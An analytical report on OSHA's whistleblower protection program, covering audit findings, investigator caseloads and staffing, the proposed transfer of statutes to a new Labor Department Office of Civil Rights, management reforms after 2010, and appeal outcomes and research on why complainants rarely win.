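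The closest thing to direct evidence of a wrong result is an example OIG gave in 2015 when defending its findings against OSHA's objections. A worker whose complaint had not received a complete review appealed to an administrative law judge and eventually obtained a settlement. This shows that an incomplete review at OSHA can end a claim that could have led to a settlement, but it doesn't show how often that happens. Workers who did not appeal would never have found out whether their claims could have succeeded.

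### Audits since 2020

The Department of Labor Office of Inspector General's *Audit and Other Reports*, which lists its work on OSHA through September 2026, contains no audit of the whistleblower program after the one on Region IX. The newest complaints in that audit date from September 2018, so they can't show how well OSHA investigates now. That audit also covers only one region, and the last test of files from several regions covers complaints OSHA received by March 2014.

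The closest later evidence is about complaints of workplace hazards, not retaliation. The Department of Labor Office of Inspector General (2023) hired an accounting firm to review 100 hazard complaint cases from fiscal 2019 and 2020. AIHA's *OSHA, Inspector General Disagree on Recommended Improvements to Agency's Process* (2023) reports that OSHA had not interviewed the complainant in half of the cases and had not obtained witness statements in 37 percent. OSHA disagreed with the Inspector General about how to improve the process. The lapses resemble those in the retaliation files, but hazard complaints go to OSHA's safety inspectors, not its whistleblower investigators.

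## Investigator numbers, caseloads and the proposed transfer of staff

The number of whistleblower investigators at OSHA rose 12 percent, from 69 in 2008 to 77 in early 2020, while the number of statutes they enforced grew from 17 to 23. OSHA completed 1,864 investigations in fiscal 2007 and two-thirds more, an average of about 3,120 a year, between fiscal 2018 and 2023. Heavy caseloads are one possible reason for the missing steps auditors found in the files. The Labor Department now proposes to split the program's staff between two offices.

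### Caseloads in 2008

In its 2009 report, GAO counted 69 investigators, eight supervisory investigators and one program manager. The number of investigators had stayed about the same since 2003, although Congress had added statutes for the program to enforce.

In October 2008, investigators had an average of 16 open cases each. Regional officials told GAO that an investigator could reasonably manage 5 to 12 at once, depending on the type of case. Regional averages ranged from 6 to 35, and the highest was nearly three times the maximum that officials considered manageable.

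Even 12 open cases per investigator was probably too many to meet the legal time limits. In fiscal 2007 OSHA closed 27 cases per investigator. An investigator who closes 27 cases a year and spends 90 days on each has about seven open at any time. With 12 open at that rate, each case would take more than five months.

Case counts also don't show how much work the cases involve. Officials had equated the work in one SOX case with that in two to six section 11(c) cases. SOX cases made up 13 percent of those OSHA closed in fiscal 2007, but they would have taken between 23 and 47 percent of investigators' time if cases under all the other statutes took as much work as a section 11(c) case.

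GAO did not assess whether OSHA had enough investigators. OSHA objected that the auditors had ignored its limited resources. GAO replied that the whistleblower program had no budget of its own, so OSHA could decide how many people to assign to it. In practice, each regional administrator divided the region's money between whistleblower investigations and OSHA's other work.

### What investigators told GAO

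Besides complex evidence and employers' lawyers, investigators named several other obstacles in GAO's survey, which had an 86 percent response rate. Eighty-three percent said the amount of information they had to gather hindered them at least moderately, and 80 percent said the same of their overall caseload. Smaller majorities said so of the employer's cooperation or responsiveness (60 percent), the number of witnesses (57 percent) and the worker's lawyer (55 percent). Investigators rated each factor separately, so the answers don't show which one caused the most delay.

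Training was a particular problem in complex cases. Every investigator had to take a two-week basic course, but it concentrated on section 11(c). Between a third and a half of respondents had received no specific training on SOX or on AIR21, the aviation statute, and nearly three-quarters ranked SOX as the law on which they most needed more training. OSHA had redesigned the course to cover all its statutes, and 24 investigators and supervisors took the new version in June 2008. But regional offices paid for training from their own budgets, and GAO doubted that everyone would be able to attend.

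Investigators couldn't always get help from the department's lawyers. Few people at the Labor Department knew much about securities or aviation rules, which other agencies enforce. Supervisors in several regions worried that this was making decisions slower and worse.

Some investigators also lacked basic equipment. Forty-five percent said their equipment did not meet the needs of the job. About 13 percent needed a laptop, and 27 percent needed a portable printer. With a printer, an investigator could have a witness sign a statement right after an interview, whereas the witness might never return one sent by mail. The lack of printers may help explain why OIG's 2010 audit found so many files without signed statements.

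More than half of the investigators spent their own money on equipment, supplies or transportation in 2007, and some in two regions spent as much as $2,000. One investigator bought a laptop because the mandatory training course required one that could run its software.

OSHA could easily have checked the investigators' claims about missing training and equipment, and it generally agreed with GAO's findings. This supports the investigators' account, even though they might be expected to blame delays on their workload and equipment rather than on their own performance.

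### The pandemic surge

Complaints to the program rose by 30 percent early in the COVID-19 pandemic, from 3,152 in February through May 2019 to 4,101 in the same months of 2020, according to OIG's August 2020 audit.

Of the 2020 complaints, 1,618 were related to COVID-19. The other 2,483 were about a fifth below the total for the same months of 2019, perhaps because many workplaces had closed. COVID-19 complaints kept arriving after the period OIG studied, and Law360's *Key OSHA Virus Whistleblower Insights From Watchdog Audit* cites OSHA figures showing 2,660 by August 25.

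The program had meanwhile shrunk from 126 full-time equivalents (FTEs, the budget unit for one full-time employee over a year) in 2019 to 120 in 2020. At the end of February 2020, OSHA had 84 investigator positions but only 77 investigators, one of them on military leave. It hired another in May and expected one more in June, which would leave five positions vacant.

The first four columns of figures in this table come from OIG's data or follow directly from them. The last column is the number of 2020 complaints divided by the number of investigators.

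| Region | Investigators | Complaints, Feb.–May 2019 | Complaints, Feb.–May 2020 | Increase | 2020 complaints per investigator |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boston | 8 | 189 | 277 | 47% | 35 |
| New York | 9 | 244 | 350 | 43% | 39 |
| Philadelphia | 7 | 361 | 451 | 25% | 64 |
| Atlanta | 14 | 595 | 665 | 12% | 48 |
| Chicago | 15 | 535 | 785 | 47% | 52 |
| Dallas | 7 | 334 | 475 | 42% | 68 |
| Kansas City | 4 | 186 | 200 | 8% | 50 |
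| Denver | 5 | 214 | 262 | 22% | 52 |
| San Francisco | 5 | 363 | 471 | 30% | 94 |
| Seattle | 3 | 131 | 165 | 26% | 55 |
| All regions | 77 | 3,152 | 4,101 | 30% | 53 |

San Francisco had the heaviest load, with 94 complaints per investigator in four months of 2020. It had received 73 per investigator in the same months of 2019, more than any other region received during the 2020 surge. The region would have needed about nine investigators instead of five to match the national average in 2020.

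OIG reported that the national average rose from 41 complaints per investigator in 2019 to 53 in 2020. Both averages match a calculation using the 2020 staff list, so the increase reflects only the additional complaints. If OSHA had more investigators in 2019, the average caseload grew by more than OIG reported.

Most complaints did not become investigations. OSHA closed 2,220 at intake and referred 568 to states that run their own safety programs, and 180 were still waiting for a decision at the end of May. It docketed 1,133 for investigation, about 15 per investigator. It docketed 25 percent of the COVID-19 complaints and 29 percent of the others. The surge therefore brought in slightly weaker complaints on average, but investigators still had to screen them all.

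The investigators OIG interviewed said they put new complaints first and delayed work on open cases. As a result, workers who had complained before the pandemic probably bore much of the delay caused by the surge.

According to OIG's interviews with three investigators and one regional supervisor, open cases per investigator ranged from 15 to 40 in 2019, depending on the region, and from 19 to 45 in 2020. The interviewees thought an investigator should have at most 20. In 2008, officials had told GAO the limit was 12. The later limit may be higher because investigators were doing most of their work by phone and email by 2020, which saves travel time, or because they had become used to heavier caseloads. OIG's figures are less reliable than GAO's because GAO interviewed officials in all ten regions.

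#### What OSHA did about it

OSHA changed little in response to the surge. Before the pandemic, it had approved a trial of faster screening for section 11(c) complaints in its New York region, and the trial began on May 1, 2020. Under the trial, if a complaint was late or belonged with a state program, the investigator could close it by letter without first contacting the worker for more information.

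OSHA had also moved some old cases from overloaded regions to less busy ones. This was practical because investigators no longer needed to be near the workplace. But OSHA did not move the new complaints, even though investigators in San Francisco were receiving nearly three times as many as those in Boston.

OIG recommended that OSHA fill the five vacancies, consider extending the New York screening trial to every region, and develop a plan to distribute complaints more evenly. OSHA agreed to all three recommendations, and OIG has since marked them as closed, but we can't tell from that how even the caseloads became. Staffing rose for a time, to 137 FTEs in fiscal 2022 and 145 in fiscal 2023.

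### Staff numbers since 2022

*Proposed Changes to DOL's Administration of Whistleblower Protections*, an article by Conn Maciel Carey, a law firm that advises employers, reports that staff fell from 145 in 2023 to 114 in 2025 while docketed complaints rose. OSHA's budget request for fiscal 2027 confirms the 2023 figure but gives two different figures for 2025.

| Fiscal year | FTEs | Funding | Complaints received | Complaints docketed | Docketed per FTE |
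|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 137 | $21.5 million | – | – | – |
| 2023 | 145 | $22.5 million | 15,758 | 3,243 | 22 |
| 2024 | 130 | $22.5 million | – | – | – |
| 2025 | 141 or 114 | $26.0 million | 14,125 | 3,352 | 24 or 29 |
| 2026 (budgeted) | 114 | $22.5 million | 13,701 (expected) | – | – |
| 2027 (requested) | 76 | $16.7 million | – | – | – |

The request's summary tables list an actual figure of 141 FTEs for the program in fiscal 2025. A table of past budgets in the same document lists 114, which was probably an estimate from the year before. Ogletree Deakins' summary of the fiscal 2026 request shows 114 FTEs for fiscal 2026, unchanged from 2025.

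Other figures in the fiscal 2027 request fit 141 better. OSHA planned to complete 21 percent fewer investigations in fiscal 2026 than it had in fiscal 2025. Cutting staff from 141 to 114 would be a similar reduction, 19 percent. If the program had 114 employees in both years, OSHA was planning for each of them to complete about a fifth fewer investigations, and the request gives no reason for that. Spending on full-time salaries was also due to fall, from $17.1 million to $14.7 million.

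The large reduction therefore seems to fall in fiscal 2026, not in the two years before it. The 114 for 2026 is what OSHA budgeted for, and the actual number may differ. Total funding for 2026 is the same as in 2023 but covers 31 fewer employees.

Docketed complaints per employee rose by 6 percent between fiscal 2023 and 2025 if the 2025 count is 141 employees, and by 31 percent if it is 114. If OSHA dockets as many complaints in fiscal 2026 as it did in 2025, the load will be about 29 per employee, so the 31 percent increase may have come a year later than the law firm said.

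Many of these employees are supervisors, managers or support staff. In early 2020, 77 of the program's 120 FTEs (64 percent) were investigators. If that share has held, OSHA had about 93 investigators in 2023 and 90 in 2025, and the 2026 budget would pay for about 73. Each investigator would then have an average of 35 docketed complaints in 2023, 37 in 2025 and 46 in 2026. In fiscal 2007, investigators closed an average of 27 cases each, and most of them already said their caseloads were slowing them down.

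### The proposed Office of Civil Rights

For fiscal 2027, which began on October 1, 2026, the Labor Department asked Congress to fund a new Office of Civil Rights. OSHA would keep section 11(c), and the new office would take over the other 24 whistleblower statutes. OSHA would give up 38 of its 114 whistleblower employees and $5.5 million. Any whistleblower law that Congress passes for AI employees would presumably go to the new office too.

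Investigating retaliation would be only part of the office's work. According to the Department of Labor, it would also:

- handle discrimination complaints by the department's own employees and by people in the job programs it funds, which is currently the work of a 23-person Civil Rights Center;
- check that federal contractors comply with laws on hiring veterans and people with disabilities, which is the remaining work of the Office of Federal Contract Compliance Programs.

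The department requested 110 employees and $35.4 million. Transfers would fill 61 of the positions, with 38 employees from OSHA and 23 from the Civil Rights Center. In the request, the department didn't specify how it would divide the 110 between retaliation complaints and other work, and it said employees would cross-train in one another's programs.

To justify the transfer, the department says the other statutes, which account for about 30 percent of the complaints OSHA receives, have led to "a significant increase in case processing time", weakening enforcement of section 11(c). It gives no figures to support this. It also argues that a separate office could more easily hire and develop investigators with specialized knowledge, especially of the financial statutes.

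The argument about expertise is good. OSHA made about 134 SOX determinations a year between fiscal 2018 and 2023. Spread evenly over 77 investigators, that is fewer than two each, which isn't enough to learn much about securities law. If 64 percent of the 38 transferred employees were investigators, each would get five or six SOX cases a year. But they would gain less expertise if they also had to learn the rules on veterans and disability discrimination.

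#### Objections to the plan

Bloomberg Law's *Trump's DOL Civil Rights Office Plan Sparks Efficiency Concerns* (2026) gives the main objections. Richard Miller, a former labor policy director for the Democrats on the House education and labor committee, said that if OSHA is overburdened, Congress should give it money for its backlog. He called the reorganization "boxology" and predicted that the cases sent to a smaller office would "rot".

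Hema Steele, a lawyer at Conn Maciel Carey, pointed out that many complaints allege violations of both section 11(c) and another statute. The aircraft mechanic might have reported a skipped inspection and a missing guardrail shortly before the airline fired her. OSHA would have to investigate whether the airline fired her for reporting the guardrail, and the Office of Civil Rights would have to investigate whether it fired her for reporting the inspection. Unless the offices agreed that one would handle both claims, they could interview the same managers about the same decision and reach different conclusions.

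Today one investigator can consider both claims together. Steele said combining the department's investigations might bring some efficiencies, but she hoped the department would have a plan before making the change. Her colleague Letitia Silas asked how the new office would assign cases and train its staff. Miller said earlier proposals for a separate whistleblower office had stalled over how to divide the statutes.

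#### Is 38 the right number?

Moving 38 employees would give the new office a third of the staff for about 30 percent of the complaints. Conn Maciel Carey notes that this roughly matches the share of docketed complaints that came under the other statutes in recent years. If 30 percent of the complaints docketed in fiscal 2025 had gone to the new office, it would have had about 1,006, or 26 per employee, and OSHA would have had 2,346, or 31 per employee.

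This comparison assumes that every case takes the same amount of work. The officials' estimate that SOX cases take two to six times the work allows a rough adjustment. SOX accounted for 13 percent of the determinations under the 24 other statutes between fiscal 2018 and 2023. If the remaining 87 percent took as much work as section 11(c) cases, the new office would need between 37 and 47 of the 114 employees to match OSHA's workload per person.

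By this estimate, 38 is close to the minimum. It would be enough only if a SOX case took at most about 2.3 times the work of a section 11(c) case. The number needed is probably higher, because officials told GAO that aviation, nuclear and environmental cases were also especially complex. But those estimates are from 2008, and about a third of the cases under the other statutes come from trucking, which officials did not single out as difficult.

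The split would also leave both offices short of staff, because the same 114 people would have the same complaints to investigate, at least until specialization made them faster. OSHA would have fewer complicated cases, but also a third fewer employees. It nevertheless set a target of 185 days for the average age of its open investigations in fiscal 2027, compared with 260 in fiscal 2026.

### The House bill and the position in late 2026

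The Labor Department may not need permission from Congress to move the work. Labor lawyers told Bloomberg Law that the 24 statutes give authority to the Secretary of Labor, who can assign it to another office in the department. But the department needs money for the employees.

On June 9, 2026, the House Appropriations Committee's *Committee Approves FY27 Labor, Health and Human Services, and Education Appropriations Act* (2026) announced a 34 to 28 vote for a bill to fund the Department of Labor. The bill would give OSHA $576.9 million, about $52 million less than in fiscal 2026 and slightly less than the administration had requested, according to Safety+Health's *House Appropriations Committee approves bill that would cut safety agency budgets*. The Senate committee had not yet published its version.

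The bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *H.R. 9260* (2026), reserves $210.1 million of OSHA's money for federal safety enforcement, the amount the administration requested. It doesn't set an amount for whistleblower investigations. The paragraph on Departmental Management, the account that would pay for the Office of Civil Rights, doesn't mention the new office. Congress often puts such details in the report that accompanies a bill, so their absence from the text isn't conclusive.

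The total for that account suggests that the committee may not have intended to fund the Office of Civil Rights. The bill provides $241.9 million of the $329 million requested from general funds. Part of the difference comes from the department's international labor bureau, which the bill would eliminate, according to Bloomberg Government's *House Republicans Advance Budget Cuts for Labor Department* (2026). The bill also keeps the Women's Bureau, which the department wanted to close. After adjusting for both, the account is still about $40 million below the request, which is more than the office's entire $35.4 million. The committee could instead have meant to cut other offices.

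Another clause of the House bill would make it hard for the department to fund the transfer by moving money between programs. The department could not use its transfer authority to create a program or to increase an existing program's budget by more than 3 percent. If it sent the 38 employees to its existing Civil Rights Center, and the Center's budget before the transfer were still $7.6 million, a 3 percent increase would add about $228,000, enough to pay for one or two of them.

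COSSA, an association that lobbies for social science research, expected fiscal 2027 to begin under a continuing resolution (*Analysis of the FY 2027 House LHHS Appropriations Bill*, June 2026). A continuing resolution is a temporary law that normally keeps agencies at the previous year's funding and bars them from starting new programs. OSHA would then have about the same whistleblower budget as in fiscal 2026, and the department would have no new money for the Office of Civil Rights.

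These documents all predate the fiscal year, so they do not show whether the department had moved any staff or statutes by December 2026. The secretary may be able to reassign the statutes without Congress, so the lack of a funded office would not prove that OSHA still handles them all.

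## Management reforms after the audits

Between 2010 and 2015, OSHA gave the whistleblower program its own directorate, budget line, manual and online complaint form, largely in response to criticism from auditors. Case files became more complete, but investigations took longer. OSHA never introduced the quality measures that could have shown whether the reforms worked.

### What GAO found in 2010

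GAO's *Whistleblower Protection* (2010) reported that the Labor Department had not completed any of the eight recommendations from GAO's January 2009 audit. The department was working on one, had taken steps that GAO considered inadequate on two, and had done nothing about the other five.

The program had no goals of its own in the department's strategic plan or OSHA's budget requests. OSHA tracked only the program's speed, and GAO warned that this could encourage investigators to close cases too early.

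Regions could still shift whistleblower staff and money to other work, and OSHA did not track the program's spending separately. In fiscal 2010 OSHA received funding for 25 more investigators, but its budget office did not check whether regions used the new positions for whistleblower cases.

OSHA's enforcement directorate had proposed dividing the 25 positions by caseload and case complexity, and the head of OSHA had endorsed the proposal. San Francisco was supposed to get five investigators but got two, while Dallas was supposed to get one and got four. Yet 69 percent of San Francisco's new complaints came under statutes other than section 11(c) and the trucking law, compared with 27 percent nationally. OSHA said it had explained the final allocation to every regional administrator, but some told GAO they didn't know how the decision had been made.

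Training was also uneven. Nearly all investigators had taken the first of two mandatory courses, but only about 60 percent had taken or registered for the second, which covered the statutes other than section 11(c). In at least two regions, the supervisors who approved investigators' decisions had no formal whistleblower training.

GAO recommended that OSHA:

1. ensure that all investigators complete the mandatory training;
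2. require their supervisors to complete it too;
3. track the program's spending and staff separately, and report them to Congress every year;
4. write an action plan, with milestones, for fixing its weak oversight of the program;
5. set goals for the program and measure progress toward them.

OSHA agreed to the first two and promised to finish the training within 18 months. It neither agreed nor disagreed with the other three, and said it would complete an internal review before deciding how to fix its oversight. GAO replied that after 20 years of reviews, OSHA already had much of the information it needed.

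GAO eventually closed the first four recommendations as implemented and the fifth as not implemented. In March 2014, the Labor Department added a goal for the program to its strategic plan, with two measures but no baseline or target for either.

Michaels (2014), then the head of OSHA, told a Senate subcommittee in April 2014 that the agency had implemented all the recommendations from GAO and the Department of Labor's Office of Inspector General (OIG). But OIG's 2015 audit found that OSHA had not introduced the performance measures it had promised in 2010. OSHA's plan for fiscal 2013 included two measures of quality, the shares of cases that met technical and substantive requirements, but the agency never used them.

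### OSHA's own review

Three OSHA regional managers, Lucero, Mahlum and Wulff, carried out the internal review. After visiting five regions and surveying staff, they made 81 recommendations in *OSHA's Whistleblower Protection Program Review* (2010). They noted that a task force had already told OSHA in 1998 that the program lacked management support, and they concluded that fixing problems one at a time had not worked.

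The review also provides some evidence on whether poor investigations led to wrong decisions, which the outside audits did not test. The team found cases in which investigators had not tested the evidence properly or had analyzed it incorrectly, and it considered this a cause of inconsistent outcomes. It blamed poor training, weak oversight, heavy caseloads and vague policies. But the team did not fully audit the case files or report how many such cases it found.

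### What OSHA changed

OSHA announced its main reforms on August 1, 2011. In March 2012 it moved the program's national office out of the enforcement directorate, whose main job is overseeing safety inspections. The office became a separate directorate later that year. Michaels told the Senate that the new directorate's director reported to him, but GAO recorded that the director reported to his deputy. The ten regional administrators were still responsible for investigations after the reorganization.

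The program has had its own line in OSHA's budget since fiscal 2012. This lets Congress and the public see how much OSHA plans to spend on it, but it doesn't guarantee the amount is enough.

In September 2011, OSHA released its first new investigations manual since 2003 (OSHA, 2011). OIG found that the manual lacked specific requirements for the five newest statutes, although OSHA was already enforcing four of them when it published the manual. OSHA added a chapter on remedies and settlements in April 2015, and the current edition dates from 2022.

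OSHA also clarified how much evidence a merit finding requires. Harbin sent the guidance, *Clarification of the Investigative Standard for OSHA Whistleblower Investigations*, to regional administrators on April 20, 2015. Bond, Schoeneck & King's *OSHA Clarifies the Standard for Whistleblower Claims* (2015) reports concern that the manual's wording was ambiguous. Under the new guidance, OSHA has reasonable cause if it believes that a reasonable judge *could* rule for the worker. Suppose the aircraft mechanic's case depends on whether a judge believes her or her manager, and the investigator thinks she has a 40 percent chance of winning. OSHA should find in her favor, because a reasonable judge could believe her. National Law Review's *OSHA Issues New Whistleblower Guidance* reports that OSHA later put this standard in its manual and applied it to each element of a violation.

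OSHA began accepting whistleblower complaints online in December 2013. In 2012, it had set up a Whistleblower Protection Advisory Committee to recommend improvements. Its charter had to be renewed every two years, and OSHA announced a renewal in April 2016 (OSHA 2016). But the committee did not meet in 2017, and that December OSHA said it would re-evaluate the committee's work, according to the Sabin Center for Climate Change Law's *OSHA Advisory Committees Suspended*. Without another renewal, the charter would have expired in 2018.

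#### Cooperation with the Department of Transportation

In March 2014, GAO reported on how OSHA worked with the Department of Transportation. Retaliation complaints by transportation workers had risen from 508 in fiscal 2008 to 821 in fiscal 2013. The two departments had written agreements on aviation and rail complaints, but the agreements did not make clear who would provide training or how regional offices would refer cases to each other. Neither department monitored whether referrals arrived.

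GAO recommended that both departments revise their agreements to assign responsibilities and provide for monitoring. OSHA believed the existing agreements were sufficient. In 2015 GAO closed the recommendation as implemented after reviewing a new agreement on trucking complaints. The departments decided not to write a similar agreement for the auto industry because few workers had complained.

GAO's decision to close the recommendation shows that the trucking agreement contained the right provisions, but it does not show that more referrals reached the Department of Transportation. In its audit that year, OIG found that OSHA had agreements with other agencies covering fewer than half of its 22 statutes, and that those agreements did not specify when or how to pass information on.

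### Which measures improved

The table pairs each reform with a measure it should have affected. Other things changed at the same time, including the number of statutes and complaints, so an improvement doesn't prove that the reform caused it.

| Reform | Measure | Before | After | Improved? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training and new manual (2011) | Files with a missing step | 80% (2009) | 18% (2012–14) | Probably, but the tests differed |
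| Dedicated supervisors (by 2014) | Files with no sign of supervisory review | 50% (2009) | 9% (2012–14) | Probably |
| Separate directorate (2012) | San Francisco caseload relative to national average | 32% above (fiscal 2010) | 57% above (fiscal 2018) | No |
| Hiring and budget line (2010–12) | Investigators | 69 (January 2010) | 77 (early 2020) | Slightly |
| New appeal procedures (2012) | Pending section 11(c) reviews | 246 (August 2010) | About 40 (April 2014) | Yes, at first |
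| Online filing (2013) | Complaints received per year | About 6,100 (October 2012 to March 2014) | 15,758 (fiscal 2023) | Yes |
| Clarified standard (2015) | Merit findings as a share of determinations | 2% (fiscal 2014) | 1.1% (fiscal 2018–23) | No |
| Trucking agreement (2015) | Alleged violations not passed to the responsible agency | 23% (2015 audit) | No later figure | Unknown |
| All reforms together | Average length of an investigation | 150 days (reported 2010) | 279 days (early 2020) | No |

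OSHA completed all the reforms in the table, but the evidence that they worked is strongest for case files and appeals. For example, supervisors reviewed more files. In seven of the 12 files that still lacked a review in 2015, the supervisor had done the investigation and nobody else had checked it.

More than 200 appeals reviews were still pending in October 2013, a year after OSHA introduced the new procedures, but the backlog then fell to about 40 in six months. The improvement didn't last, and by fiscal 2024 the average pending review was 332 days old.

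Michaels also told the Senate that OSHA had eliminated a backlog of more than 300 overdue section 11(c) complaints. However, a footnote to his testimony shows that the number of complaints more than 90 days old had fallen by only 15 percent in two years, from 2,034 to 1,726.

Online filing made it easier to complain, but few of the additional complaints became investigations. Complaints rose by nearly 160 percent, while the number that OSHA docketed for investigation rose only about 9 percent, from roughly 2,980 a year to 3,243.

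The share of merit findings fell after the standard was clarified, and positive outcomes stayed at about a quarter. The clarification should have led to more merit findings, or to more settlements by employers who expected to lose.

The reforms did not necessarily fail. Lloyd Chinn, a lawyer whose firm represents employers, told Safety+Health that he favored improving the process but questioned whether there was evidence that OSHA's conclusions were wrong. Even if those conclusions were right, the reforms should have made investigations faster or fairer, and investigations did not get faster.

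OSHA could have learned more about fairness by checking its own files. Its rules required headquarters staff to review each region at least every four years. According to OIG, only two regional reviews since 2011 had covered the whistleblower program, and the reviewers asked managers whether they followed procedures but didn't check whether investigations were complete. OSHA had also drafted a checklist for supervisors, but regional staff didn't use it because they thought it was optional. Five years later, in its San Francisco audit, OIG was still recommending that OSHA track whether investigators completed the essential steps.

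### More statutes than staff

The best defense of OSHA is that Congress gave the program more work than it could handle. OSHA enforced 18 whistleblower statutes in June 2010 and 22 by 2014. Safety+Health's *DOL renews whistleblower committee charter* reports that Michaels told senators in 2014 that funding had not kept pace with these responsibilities. The Obama administration requested over $4 million more for fiscal 2015.

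Lucero and colleagues had estimated how much staff the program needed. They concluded that an investigator could complete about 25 cases a year, or 20 in regions with many complex cases, and should have no more than eight open at once. When an investigator has more open cases, each one takes longer, so the investigator finishes fewer and the backlog grows. Between fiscal 2005 and 2010, the number of cases each investigator completed had fallen by about a quarter.

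By that standard, the program was short of investigators even when its staff was the largest in recent years. OSHA docketed 3,243 complaints in fiscal 2023, which would require about 130 investigators at 25 cases each, but it probably had about 93. The estimate of 130 doesn't account for complex cases or the backlog.

OSHA hired more people after the audits. Michaels reported that it had added more than 35 full-time employees since 2009, increasing its whistleblower field staff by 48 percent. But some of the new employees were supervisors, and by early 2020 OSHA had only eight more investigators than in January 2010. Public Employees for Environmental Responsibility (PEER), an advocacy group, had warned in 2011 that the reorganization would take investigators out of the field unless Congress funded more staff. The figures don't show how much of the shortfall came from promoting investigators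 and how much from later staff losses.

OSHA also had no power to fix the weaknesses in section 11(c), so Michaels asked Congress to extend the 30-day filing deadline to 180 days, adopt the "contributing factor" test, and give workers preliminary reinstatement, a hearing before a judge and the right to move delayed cases to federal court. He estimated that a 180-day deadline would have made about 600 more complaints eligible for investigation over three years. One worker said his employer fired him after a chemical spilled on him from a tanker truck with a faulty gauge, but OSHA could not investigate because he had filed one day late. Section 11(c) still has the 30-day deadline.

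A lack of money and legal authority only partly explains the program's problems. Without waiting for Congress, OSHA could have required supervisors to use its checklist, given San Francisco the five investigators it had originally planned, or published targets for the program.

### Proposals to take the program out of OSHA

Some critics thought the program would never do well inside OSHA. On July 14, 2010, PEER, the Government Accountability Project and the National Whistleblowers Center asked Labor Secretary Hilda Solis to move the program to a new national office with its own budget, staff and leadership. They wanted whistleblower cases to stop competing with safety inspections for attention, and one office to set national standards.

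In an internal OSHA survey, 35 percent of managers and 47 percent of other staff wanted the whistleblower program to leave the agency. Another 45 percent of managers and 44 percent of other staff wanted it to become a separate directorate within OSHA, which is the option OSHA chose.

PEER's *Labor Ponders Breaking up Troubled Whistleblower Program* describes a different plan that the Labor Department considered that autumn. The department would have moved 18 statutes elsewhere and left OSHA with section 11(c), the source of about two-thirds of complaints. PEER opposed the plan because it thought splitting the program would do more harm than good. The White House budget office blocked the plan and said the program should stay together, according to PEER's *Labor Department Whiffs on Whistleblower Reform*. The department's fiscal 2027 proposal would divide the statutes in much the same way.

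Others thought the main problem was that each region made its own decisions. Johnson reports in *Whistleblower program to undergo changes* that Richard Renner of the National Whistleblowers Center welcomed the 2011 reforms but wanted a central office to decide cases. PEER objected that the program's new managers would still report to the same regional administrators.

Lucero and colleagues had considered running the program centrally but rejected it. They argued that so many people would be hard to supervise from Washington, and that regional offices were better placed to monitor state programs. As regional managers, they also had an interest in keeping control of the program. They believed that clear policies, comprehensive training and a strong audit program would make the regions consistent. OSHA provided new policies and more training, but OIG's 2015 findings show that it did not build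 the strong audit program that their case against centralization partly depended on.

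## Appeal results and academic studies of why few complainants win

OSHA finds for the worker in about 1 percent of determinations, and the reforms after 2010 did not raise that share. Lawyers who defend employers tend to say most complaints are weak. Others blame legal rules that exclude people whose employers retaliated, or investigations that miss the retaliation. Settlements also remove strong cases before OSHA decides them, but they don't explain why the agency dismisses more than half of the complaints it dockets.

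One case can fit all three explanations. Suppose the aircraft mechanic complains 95 days after the airline fires her, five days past the AIR21 deadline, and OSHA dismisses her complaint. The airline's lawyer can call the complaint weak, and her own lawyer can blame the deadline. If she spent two weeks of that time in intensive care and the investigator never asked why she was late, the investigation was also flawed.

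### Results on appeal

Appeals are a partial check on OSHA because someone else looks at the case. GAO counted the results of appeals that closed in fiscal 2007.

| | OSHA's appeals committee | Administrative law judges | Administrative Review Board |
|---|---|---|---|
| Appeals | 69 | 207 | 50 |
| Settled or decided for the worker | 0 | 71 (34%) | 4 (8%) |
| Dismissed or denied | 68 | 81 | 25 |
| Withdrawn | 1 | 34 | 4 |
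| Moved to federal court | – | 21 | 4 |
| Sent back to a judge | – | – | 8 |
| Worker's earlier win reversed or award reduced | – | – | 5 |

The appeals committee, which reviews dismissals under section 11(c) and two smaller statutes, sent three cases back for a new investigation. It then denied two of them, and the worker in the third withdrew. At the board, all four results that favored workers were settlements, and the board took away or cut the awards of five workers who had won before a judge.

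Only some workers appeal, so the 34 percent figure does not mean that OSHA wrongly dismissed a third of complaints. In fiscal 2007 OSHA dismissed about 450 complaints under the statutes that let workers appeal to a judge, and the 71 appeals equal only 16 percent of that number. The comparison is inexact because many of the appeals came from earlier dismissals. Workers who didn't appeal may have had weaker claims, or they may have had good claims but no money for a lawyer.

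Most of the 71 favorable results were probably settlements too. Among the early SOX cases before judges, 42 settled and workers won six. If the same split applied in fiscal 2007, judges ruled for about nine workers. A settlement doesn't prove that OSHA misjudged the evidence it had. A ruling for the worker doesn't prove it either, because the judge may have seen documents that the investigator never did.

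The committee's record is no better as a measure of error. The committee works from the file, so it won't hear from a witness the investigator never called unless it reopens the case. Employers also have little reason to settle during its review.

GAO's count still appears to be the most detailed for whistleblower appeals. The Office of Administrative Law Judges' *Quarterly Report on Case Inventory for 4th Quarter FY 2025* has separate charts of closed cases by subject and by type of decision, but they don't show how many whistleblowers won or settled.

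### Did SOX complainants lose on the facts or on the law?

The most detailed study of why complainants lose is *Unfulfilled Expectations* (2007), by Richard Moberly, a law professor at the University of Nebraska. It covers every SOX decision OSHA made on complaints filed between August 2002 and July 2005, and every SOX decision by the department's judges up to June 2006. Moberly and his assistants recorded more than 100 details of each decision, including the reasons for it. When several of them read the same OSHA decisions, they agreed on 96 percent of the entries.

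Of 491 complainants at OSHA, 57 settled and 72 withdrew. OSHA decided 361 cases and found for the worker in 13, or 3.6 percent. Judges decided 93 cases and found for the worker in six, one of them because the employer didn't show up.

Moberly sorted the reasons for ruling against workers into three groups. Procedural reasons were mostly missed deadlines. "Boundary" reasons meant that SOX did not cover the employer, the worker, the report or the punishment. Causation reasons meant that the report had not led to the punishment, or that the employer would have acted anyway. The table gives the share of employer wins in which each reason appeared. Many decisions gave more than one reason.

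| Reason for ruling against the worker | OSHA (324 cases) | Judges (83 cases) |
|---|---|---|
| Any procedural reason | 21% | 40% |
| – Complaint filed too late | 19% | 34% |
| Any boundary reason | 50% | 67% |
| – Employer not covered | 15% | 29% |
| – Report not protected | 18% | 24% |
| Any causation reason | 45% | 24% |
| Causation reasons only | 33% | 5% |

Two-thirds of OSHA's rulings against workers rested at least partly on a legal bar, as did 95 percent of the judges' rulings. Judges held hearings in only 26 of the 93 cases they decided. They also often upheld OSHA for a different reason than the one it gave. In cases OSHA had dismissed on causation, judges who agreed with the result cited legal reasons 17 times and causation 13 times. So a judge's dismissal of an appeal doesn't necessarily confirm OSHA's findings about the employer's motives.

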